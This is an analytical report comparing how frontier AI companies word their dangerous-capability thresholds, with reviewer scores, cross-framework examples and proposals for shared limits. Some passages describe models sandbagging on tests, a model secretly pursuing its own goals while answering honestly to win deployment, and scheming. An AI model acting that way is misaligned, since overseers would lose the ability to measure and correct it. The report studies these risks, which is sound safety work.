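Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and High if it gave significant uplift towards such a scenario without enabling it. Meta planned to stop developing a Critical model, but only to withhold a High one from release.

One reader objected that the High and Critical levels were hard to tell apart. For example, a model might solve nine of the ten technical problems an attacker faces. The attacker could probably solve the tenth using a library, but could never have solved the other nine alone. An assessor could rate the model High because it does not solve every problem, or Critical because the attacker could not succeed without it.

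Version 2 changed the main test from "uniquely enable", defined as being "an essential controlling factor", to "substantially contribute", defined as being "a material factor". This partly answers the objection. The model in the example is clearly a material factor, so the assessor does not have to classify it further where a substantial contribution is enough. The definitions help less where the difference between the two terms still matters. The model is arguably essential, but the attacker still has to do some of the work, so it is unclear whether the model is a "controlling" factor.

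### The changes side by side

| Version | Detail added | Detail removed | Terms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Topics that the safety argument must cover | Preset tests; sixfold buffer; 1% rule | – |
| Anthropic 2.1 | State-programme threshold, with a start and end point | – | – |
| Anthropic 3.0 | COVID-19 comparison for novel weapons | Baseline, time and funding for known weapons; start and end point for novel weapons; cyber entry | "Substantially uplift" became "significantly help" |
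| Anthropic 3.3 | Footnotes on the team, the specialists and the baseline | – | "Far beyond" COVID-19 became "comparable to or worse than" |
| Google 2.0 | Tenfold cost reduction; 2024 baseline for cyber; examples | Expert level; fixed testing intervals | "Non-expert" became "low-resourced actor" |
| Google 3.0 | – | Tenfold cost reduction; examples; level for attacks on poorly defended organisations | "Mass casualty event" became harm at "severe scale" |
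| Google 3.1 | Glossary of process terms; tracked level for weapons | – | – |
| OpenAI 2 | "Thousands" of people harmed | Low and medium levels; persuasion; biology course example | – |
| Meta 2 | Definitions of both phrases | – | "Uniquely enable" became "substantially contribute" |

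## What have outside reviewers said about the wording?

In the most detailed outside review of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI, the nonprofit that had called Anthropic's Version 2.0 a step backwards. No company scored above 50% for describing its thresholds in words or above 25% for putting numbers on them. Other reviewers have covered fewer frameworks and mostly given no scores, but some explain better why the wording matters.

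### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ran from 0%, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100%, if it could hardly be better. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the reviewers deliberately compared a young industry with practices that older industries took decades to develop.

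Three of the criteria directly concern the wording of thresholds. To meet the first, a company must describe its thresholds in words "precise enough to provide a clear signal on the level of risk" and match them to the tests it runs. The second requires at least one numerical threshold for each risk. The third requires the company to state, at least in words, the most harm it is willing to risk.

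| Company | Overall score | Thresholds in words | Thresholds in numbers | Acceptable harm in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
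| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The reviewers' standard example of a vague threshold is "meaningful uplift" with no indication of what counts as meaningful. They gave OpenAI credit for its fivefold test of AI self-improvement. They gave Anthropic some credit for the 1,000-fold scaleup in its old AI research threshold, although it had not explained how it would measure such a scaleup. They also asked why two-to-eight-hour software tasks were the right checkpoint for AI research. They gave Google only 10% for acceptable harm because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Google's scores for thresholds and for acceptable harm both fell when Version 3.0 of its framework replaced Version 2.0.

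Companies would not improve their risk analysis much by copying from each other. A framework that combined the best-scoring text on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis, the group of criteria that includes the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt good governance practices from banks or nuclear operators, but that good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet.

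The overall scores depend very little on wording, because the two criteria on thresholds make up about 4.4% of the total under the published weights (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.90). Full marks on both would have raised Anthropic's score from 34% to about 37%.

Even the scores for thresholds partly reflect things other than clear wording. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest on wording because they had several levels, such as High and Critical, while Google lost marks for having mostly one. But if a second level is defined with the same vague words, an assessor has two unclear thresholds to apply. The scores for numbers are also hard to interpret. Amazon and Magic both got 25%, although the reviewers credit Magic with giving numerical indicators and Amazon's thresholds refer only to "material uplift". Amazon earned its marks by planning to measure uplift in trials, but it did not specify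 how much would be material.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison with the EU code

In notes for its winter 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the companies' thresholds with the EU Code of Practice, which asks for "clear and measurable" ones. The index also covered three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but the institute found no published framework from any of them.

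The institute described Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds as primarily qualitative, apart from one AI research threshold each. Neither company had shown which test results corresponded to which threshold, or explained how it had chosen its thresholds. Google wrote that it identified its critical levels through "ongoing analysis" but gave no details.

xAI was the only company whose thresholds were mainly numbers. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute objected that xAI had not connected these figures to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. They also measure how a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it can do. A model with an expert's knowledge of pathogens would pass the first test if it usually refused to share it.

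These findings broadly match SaferAI's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's headings and technical vocabulary and so both reviewers were looking for the same things. They still disagreed about Meta's 2025 framework. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for specifying how securely Meta must hold a model at each level, while the institute wrote that Meta had set no standards for its safeguards to match its thresholds. Meta had written, for example, that only a small number of experts could have access to a Critical model, which one reviewer may have counted as a standard and the other only as a precaution.

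### Whether outsiders can predict or check a decision

Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has done what it promised. This matters more now that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. The reviewers point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would presumably find it much harder to prove that a company had misread "significant" than that it had missed a published deadline.

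A company could reply that its framework is mainly for learning, and that rigid wording could commit it to the wrong tests because nobody knows yet which ones will be informative. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit this purpose, but they judge that the current frameworks are better suited to experimenting inside the company than to accountability to outsiders.

Their evidence also has a gap. They scored only the frameworks and left out system cards, mainly because a card describes one model and does not bind the company in future. But companies often use system cards to explain how they interpret a threshold. OpenAI's framework, for instance, omits the cut-off scores for its biology tests, while the system card for Astra lists them beside the model's results. Outsiders can therefore check some decisions better than the scores suggest, but they still cannot predict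 those decisions, because a system card usually appears only after the company has decided.

The wording is no clearer about what must happen after a model meets a threshold. OpenAI's safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the LessWrong forum, objects that this phrase would fit any dangerous level of ability equally well. SaferAI's reviewers found the same problem across the industry, where no company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals.

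### The developer as its own examiner

In their review of Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Version 3.0 provided for an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic considered the report "significantly redacted". "Highly capable" then meant able to do a leading research team's whole job, or to "dramatically accelerate" it, in a field where rapid progress could endanger international security. Anthropic therefore had to interpret several more undefined terms to decide whether an outsider would check its reading of the thresholds.

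Other forms of outside review did not fill the gap. Anthropic's previous policy promised an outside check roughly once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on a model, but would not assess whether it had interpreted "significantly help" reasonably. Stelling and colleagues also scored all twelve companies 0% on whether they promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

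Anthropic argued that wider review was not feasible because there were no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them by committing to use them. METR has now reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report, which partly supports their argument. An independent reviewer removes the conflict of interest but still has to interpret the same undefined and qualitative terms.

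Companies don't always grade themselves leniently. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, though the wording would have let it argue otherwise. This one case doesn't show what a company would do if the finding threatened to stop its work for a year.

Williams and Freund had milder objections to the thresholds. They noted that Anthropic had not explained why it dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks, and guessed that it no longer thought them likely to cause a catastrophe. They also noticed that merging the two AI research levels changed one of Anthropic's commitments. At the old lower level, Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In Version 3.0, a comparable "strong argument" became a recommendation for the whole industry.

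Their overall view nevertheless moved from "rather negative" to more positive as they studied the policy. They thought the new Risk Reports made up for some of what Anthropic had removed, and they preferred that the company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it would not keep.

### More confidence than the tests allow

A different kind of criticism would apply even if the companies defined every term. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the frameworks treat a company's opinion about a model as a fact about the model. The paper reviews five frameworks, with Anthropic's March 2025 policy as its main case. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for a series by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they believe that building superintelligence at the present level of understanding would most likely end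 in disaster.

Anthropic wrote that a capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections". Collman and colleagues reply that this would be true only if Anthropic knew almost for certain when a model had reached the threshold. A test shows the least a model can do, because better prompting or further training may draw out more. Collman and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding the missing words to the companies' sentences. For example, they change Google's plan for models that "pose risks of severe harm" to a plan for models that Google *assesses to* pose such risks.

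Suppose 30 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and a company's tests miss it in one out of five models that have it but never raise a false alarm. The tests will catch 24 of the 30 and miss six. The company will declare 76 models below the threshold, but six of them, or about 8%, will be above it. A clearer definition of the threshold would not change that figure, because the error comes from the tests.

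The error could be much larger if models can tell when they are being tested. A model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Collman and colleagues warn that testers may have only a short period, or none, in which to detect a given ability before models learn to hide it.

They also found a contradiction in the policy. It required Anthropic to make a "compelling case" that it had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk. Yet Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI, saying it did not understand the ability well enough. In their view, a company may leave out a danger if it has estimated the risk to be small, but not if it has no estimate.

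Some of this criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues used OpenAI's 2023 framework, but the 2025 version treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also all said that they applied safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Collman and colleagues also praise Anthropic for requiring an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, because that leaves some room for error.

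Admitting that tests give a lower bound does not solve the problem, because the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, as the LessWrong critique of OpenAI's framework points out. A company can estimate an upper bound by adding a safety buffer for the ability its testers failed to draw out, but OpenAI's framework does not mention a buffer.

Collman and colleagues want companies to go further and publish probabilities for every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of. They expect critics to dispute the numbers and consider that an advantage, because a published estimate can at least be challenged. Their argument is more convincing for risks where a company has past results to draw on. It could estimate how often its tests miss an ability, for example, by recording how often users later got more out of a model than its testers had. It has no such record for dangers nobody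 has imagined, and a precise figure for those might convey the unjustified confidence that the three authors object to.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

The LessWrong critic was "moderately worried" about OpenAI's thresholds in 2025, especially those for cyber. The critic found High vague and thought Critical sounded "extremely high", but thought the High threshold for self-improvement was low enough that models below it were not frightening.

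The cyber wording mattered for more than hacking, because cyber was the only category in which High clearly called for safeguards against a misaligned model inside OpenAI. If OpenAI set that threshold too high or read it too narrowly, it could run a potentially misaligned model internally without those safeguards. The critic was less concerned about people misusing a model that OpenAI hosts itself, because small incidents would probably come first and OpenAI could then withdraw the model.

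OpenAI's later decisions partly address this criticism. OpenAI interpreted the High threshold cautiously for GPT-5.3-Codex. Astra reached the Critical threshold 17 months after OpenAI published the wording, which shows that the threshold could be reached, though it may still have been set too high.

The critic was right to warn, in a footnote to the post, that the text did not make clear whether the safeguards against misalignment applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's later complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on this point, which OpenAI had had plenty of time to clarify.

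### How far to trust the reviews

One SaferAI researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more researchers then checked all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues do not report how often the scorers initially agreed, which would have shown whether another team was likely to reach similar results. They publish a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check any of them.

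The study also contains some inconsistencies. Its text ranks Meta first for risk analysis with 30%, but the table beside it gives Meta 27% and OpenAI 28%. The summary of Meta's strengths describes its thresholds as more clearly quantitative than other companies', although Meta scored 0% for thresholds in numbers. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means very little. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The reviewers disclose this, and G42's scores for thresholds were unremarkable, with its rank due largely to governance.

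Nobody has shown that a company with a low score for wording behaves worse. Stelling and colleagues leave that question to future research. Rankings also change when reviewers look beyond the frameworks. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also judged the companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google 20%. A company whose models are far from dangerous can also promise more in its framework, since it is less likely to have to keep the promise soon.

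Individual cases are mixed. xAI, with a low overall score, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, despite promising to share test results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. But Anthropic, with the highest score, narrowed its definition of the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand one week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Specific wording did not stop either company from changing its text, but it let outsiders see exactly what had changed, which they could not have done if the first version had promised only "appropriate" security.

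Some of the findings no longer apply to the current versions. The 1,000-fold scaleup that earned Anthropic credit has been removed, as has the checkpoint that SaferAI questioned. Williams and Freund's comments on the AI research threshold concern wording that Anthropic replaced within weeks. Meta has also reworded its main test. OpenAI's rewrite has not appeared, so the complaints about OpenAI still apply in full. Most of the complaints about Google's weapons and cyber thresholds also still apply. Google might nevertheless score higher today for thresholds expressed in words, because SaferAI's reviewers gave credit for having more than one level and Version 3.1 added a second level for weapons.

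## Do different companies' thresholds mean the same thing?

Outside reviewers have mostly judged each framework separately, but knowing whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's requires comparing the frameworks' wording. A model that could guide almost any graduate to a pandemic pathogen would meet nearly all the companies' thresholds for known biological weapons, and a model that gave no help would meet none. Between those extremes, a model can meet one company's threshold but not another's, and some thresholds are too unclear to tell whether a model meets them.

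### One model under several frameworks

Suppose a company builds a model that is good at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. A biology graduate, working alone on a small budget, wants to use it to make and release a known biological agent that would kill about 300 people. The graduate's chance of success is 2 in 1,000 without generative AI, 3 in 1,000 with the models that other companies already offer, and 5 in 1,000 with the new model.

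Under OpenAI's High threshold, the graduate is clearly a "novice" and the threat is known. The model makes success 2.5 times as likely as under the 2021 baseline, which excludes chatbots. Whether it reaches High depends on whether three extra successes per thousand attempts are "meaningful" and whether they show that the model "enables" novices. The wording doesn't settle either point, but OpenAI's past decisions suggest that it would apply the safeguards anyway because it could not rule out High. The model is clearly below Critical, because the graduate is not an expert, the agent is not new and a person does the laboratory work.

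The graduate also matches Anthropic's example of someone with a basic technical background. But Anthropic's threshold covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and 300 deaths is far below the policy's examples of catastrophe, so the model probably doesn't meet the threshold, whatever "significantly help" means.

Google's wording covers the graduate, who is a low-resourced actor. For each person who tries, the model adds 0.003 × 300 = 0.9 expected deaths. Whether this counts as "additional expected harm at severe scale" depends on the meaning of "severe" and on scenarios that Google has not published. Google's lower, tracked level seems a better fit, because 300 deaths are surely at least "significant". But that level requires a "material risk", which also has no figure.

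The model probably meets Meta's test. Of every five graduates who succeed with it, three would have failed without AI, so it is hard to deny that the model is "a material factor". Two of the five would have failed even with rival models. It remains unclear whether one person counts as a "small cell" and whether an agent that kills 300 people counts as "medium-impact".

In their 2025 wording, three other companies use terms that differ in kind. Microsoft's scale, which METR reproduces, runs from low to critical, so it can classify moderate help. A model that gave "meaningful uplift" to someone with a STEM education would be High. If the help was not meaningful, the model would probably still be Medium, which requires only "some assistance" to an expert with a PhD. Amazon's threshold requires a model to enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, a standard that someone who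 fails 995 times in 1,000 does not meet. xAI's limit is on how often a model answers restricted questions, so the graduate's chances would not affect it.

The table adds two variants of the example. In one, the chances stay the same but the agent could start a pandemic that kills a million people. In the other, the agent still kills 300, but the new model raises the graduate's chance of success to 90%.

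| Threshold | Original example | Pandemic agent | 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| Google, critical level | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Meta, known weapons | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Microsoft, High | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No, if read literally | Yes |

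Amazon's threshold depends more on how often people succeed, while Anthropic's depends more on how much damage they could do, so neither is simply stricter. The model with the pandemic agent adds 3,000 expected deaths for each person who tries, yet it falls below Amazon's threshold if "reliably" is read literally. Amazon may only have meant that the model's guidance must be dependable.

Meta's published outcomes also have a gap. They pair less skilled people with medium-impact weapons and highly skilled groups with high-impact ones, so neither pair covers a graduate with a pandemic agent. An assessor would presumably still count a model that enabled this as meeting the threshold.

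### Why High, Critical and ASL-3 do not line up

OpenAI and Microsoft rate a model High if it lets a graduate make a known biological weapon. Google calls its nearest level a Critical Capability Level, and Amazon calls its own a Critical Capability Threshold, so the same ability sounds worse at those two companies. In biology, OpenAI uses "Critical" for more advanced abilities, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google has had no separate level for helping experts since February 2025.

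Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, while OpenAI's High is a level of capability that requires safeguards, so the two terms are not equivalent.

A company's labels can also change over time. METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" risk because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI now uses only High and Critical, so it would give the same ability no label today. On Microsoft's scale, it would probably be Medium. A reader who follows OpenAI's system cards from 2024 onwards could mistake the missing label for a sign that the newer model is safer.

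Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each said that they did not know whether a new model had crossed their capability threshold for biology. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold. Readers could easily mistake these labels for a ranking in which Google's model is the least dangerous.

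Test scores are easier to compare than labels, but only if companies report how they obtained them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, its access to tools, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. With these details, a reader could judge whether one company's model scored 60% and another's 50% because the first model was better or because it was tested more thoroughly. The reader would still not know whether either score met a threshold, because each company turns scores into decisions in its own way.

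### Promises that depend on rivals

The mismatch matters most where a company's promises depend on what its competitors have built. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Among other conditions, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly. But it would first have to decide whether the rival's model is High by OpenAI's definition, and the rival's system card would cover a different threshold.

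Suppose Google released the hypothetical model without extra safeguards because it judged the model below its critical level. OpenAI could rate the same model High and treat the release as a reason to relax its own safeguards, even though Google had followed its own framework.

Anthropic promises to delay development at its AI research threshold only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. But competitors do not report whether they meet Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI could truthfully state that it was well short of its own Critical threshold when it might already have crossed Anthropic's. Anthropic would have to estimate this from outside, and the harder the estimate, the less likely Anthropic is to have the clear evidence needed for the promise to apply.

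### Attempts to agree on terms

The British government once recommended thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Observers could disagree about whether the invented model meets the thresholds in several frameworks, even though the example gives exact probabilities that no real assessor would have.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks prints the companies' wording side by side, which makes the differences easier to see. It also records which of nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, each framework contains, but it does not try to translate one threshold into another. It lists both Amazon and xAI as having capability thresholds, though Amazon's describe what a person could do with a model and xAI's rely heavily on benchmark scores.

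The industry has come closest to a shared definition in biology. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus on a "non-expert uplift" threshold. A model meets it by "significantly enabling" people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources.

The Forum found that every company qualified uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and warned that such subjective terms could make it hard to compare companies' results. It suggested that the industry might later agree on a meaning for "significant". It did not settle on a baseline, partly because a fixed year might prove too inflexible in the long term. It also could not say how much evidence an assessor needs.

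The Forum partly answered this by listing five kinds of task that could indicate that a model had reached the threshold, including acquiring materials, troubleshooting protocols and planning research independently. Each counts only if the model performs it "significantly better" than the baseline, so the list meant to make the threshold usable still depends on the undefined word "significantly".

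The companies also agree less than the consensus suggests. Because of the word "or", help with obtaining a pathogen could be enough to meet the threshold, while Anthropic and Amazon require help that extends to deploying a weapon. The Forum also says the help must meaningfully reduce the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled people need. A model that only saved such people time could therefore qualify, yet six months later Google decided that the time Gemini 3 Pro saved was not enough to reach Google's own critical level.

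The companies also attach different consequences to the threshold. The Forum recommends using it mainly to decide whether to do further assessments or add safeguards. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

### A standard list of precursor abilities

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. This may be a better goal than agreeing on what "significant" means. Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, uses the example of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. An assessor would test for each skill separately, and companies would specify which skills require which safeguards. Since every company would use the same list, outsiders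 could compare their results.

Pistillo considers several objections. Experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe, new abilities may appear faster than anyone can update the list, and an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. It might also be quicker to agree on more detailed definitions of the phrases companies already use. He replies that experts could start with the skills they agree on, and that the Frontier Model Forum could produce a first version before the formal standards bodies take over. A standard for measuring the energy efficiency of servers began the same way, with an industry consortium.

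The proposal seems better suited to dangers from a model acting alone than to uplift. A model that lacks a skill needed for scheming cannot scheme, but if it lacks a skill needed to make a weapon, the graduate may supply it. To rule out significant help, an assessor would still have to study what the person and the model could do together.

### Laws that require thresholds but not shared ones

A draft of the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by Pistillo, would have required signatories to define risk tiers, "where possible", on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The final version, as quoted by METR, requires the tiers to be measurable, refer to what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company can meet these conditions with tiers that differ from every other company's.

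California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish thresholds, but each company decides their content, including whether to have more than one tier. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. These laws make it easier to hold a company to its own wording, but they do not require different companies to use a word in the same way.

A duty to define tiers can lead a company to give more detail. OpenAI's legal filing, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives examples for Tier 2 in weapons that the Preparedness Framework doesn't give for High, the counterpart level. A Tier 2 model provides accurate, detailed information, similar to a conversation with a specialist. This information enables successful troubleshooting, and a non-specialist would struggle to find it online.

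By those examples, the invented model is probably in Tier 2, because it is good at troubleshooting. An assessor can check a model against the examples because they describe the quality of its advice and do not require anyone to succeed with it. But the threshold requires that novices can actually create a threat, so the examples measure something slightly different.

The highest cyber tier in the filing, Tier 3, has the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met in September. Unless OpenAI has since added a Tier 4, Astra has reached every cyber tier, although under the European code there should be one it has not reached.

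OpenAI has also supported national rules. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, including California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied only California's requirement that large developers explain their thresholds, the thresholds could still differ from company to company. In September, OpenAI went further and called on governments to develop common measurements and "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping development.

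### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI had by then been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In November, OpenAI suggested a measure that companies could share. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time alongside the essay. On a logarithmic scale, they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models.

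Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should start.

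Even this number needs a shared definition. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 1,040 units. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 1,500 scores 0.69 and appears to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing the error by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI researchers quickly replied that such an adjustment was not hard. But the companies would have to agree on it for the limit to mean the same thing at each.

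OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with two broader principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they go beyond "successive capability thresholds". Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since Pachocki does want a specific limit and a specific condition for passing it. But "sufficient" is no clearer in a shared standard than in OpenAI's own framework.

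### The case against convergence

Companies may have good reasons to set different thresholds, but these are weaker reasons for using "novice" or "critical" in different senses. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise the risks of particular uses rather than catastrophes. A company that lets people download its models might also want a lower threshold than one that hosts them, because it cannot withdraw a model after discovering a problem.

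Having different thresholds also makes it somewhat less likely that every company will make the same mistake. If every company had used Amazon's wording, the hypothetical model with the pandemic agent might have passed at all of them. When companies use different wordings, one company's finding can prompt the others to look again.

Companies could also settle on a definition too early. Anthropic has rewritten its AI research threshold three times since March 2025, after finding problems that nobody seems to have foreseen. An ISO standard started then would be finished in 2028 if it took the usual three years, and it might contain a version that Anthropic has since abandoned. A definition in a statute could be even harder to correct.

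The most serious risk is that companies agree on something weak and then stop looking for anything better. The Forum's consensus shows how easily this can happen, since six companies could accept "significantly enabling" partly because the term allowed each company's own interpretation.

A numerical threshold that companies share can also be a weak limit. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) studied reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general index of ability still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best such models (with a range of 35% to 75%), mainly because developers kept improving the later stages of training. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and companies could all comply with it while their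 models kept getting more dangerous.

Companies could avoid much of this risk by first agreeing on what to report, while each still sets its own cut-off. For example, they might all report how often biology graduates succeed at the same set of tasks without AI, with the best existing models, and with the new model. Readers could then apply OpenAI's threshold to Google's model, or Amazon's threshold to Anthropic's model, and see which disagreements come from differences between the models and which come from how the thresholds are worded.

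## Would numbers or fixed tests work better than words?

Most of the disputes over the invented biology model would disappear if companies used numerical thresholds. If the threshold were "at least twice as likely to succeed as without generative AI", an assessor who knew the two success rates could apply it immediately, and the model, at 2.5 times, would meet it. A number makes decisions easier to predict, lets outsiders check them and leaves a company less room to interpret the threshold in its own favor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists missing quantitative thresholds among the weaknesses of the companies' frameworks.

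But a number can define what a phrase means and still be hard to measure, as with Anthropic's 81-fold example. It can also be a measure of the wrong thing. xAI put numerical limits in its framework in 2025 and has since removed them, so its record offers evidence both for and against using numbers.

### xAI's two limits

xAI's current framework contains no numerical limits. The last version to include them, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) from the end of December, set two conditions for deploying a model:

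- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

Both limits first took effect in August 2025 with xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). xAI planned to add more, but had dropped both by the next summer. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, refers to "risk tiers" without listing them and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI does not explain there why it dropped the limits.

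MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first put the model in a situation that rewards lying, then ask it in a neutral setting what it believes. They count a lie if the two answers conflict. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

xAI used this score to judge the risk of losing control of a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that the test has almost nothing to do with that risk. It measures whether a model will lie because its instructions push it to, while the main danger is a model that secretly pursues its own goals. Such a model might answer honestly so that people trust and deploy it, and it would pass.

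The limit was also looser than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies. An older model, Grok 2, lied on 63% of questions, was honest on 14%, and evaded or gave no clear answer on the rest. If it had evaded another 14% of the questions instead of lying, its lying rate would have dropped to 49%, within the limit, with no increase in honest answers.

| Model | Dishonesty on MASK | Under 50%? |
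|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified version | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, with new grading | Limit no longer in force |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) dates from six days after the framework. AI Lab Watch noticed that the score in it was over the limit and that xAI had released the model anyway. xAI's reasons were that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and was intended for programming. Those may be fair points about the risk, but the limit made no exception for either.

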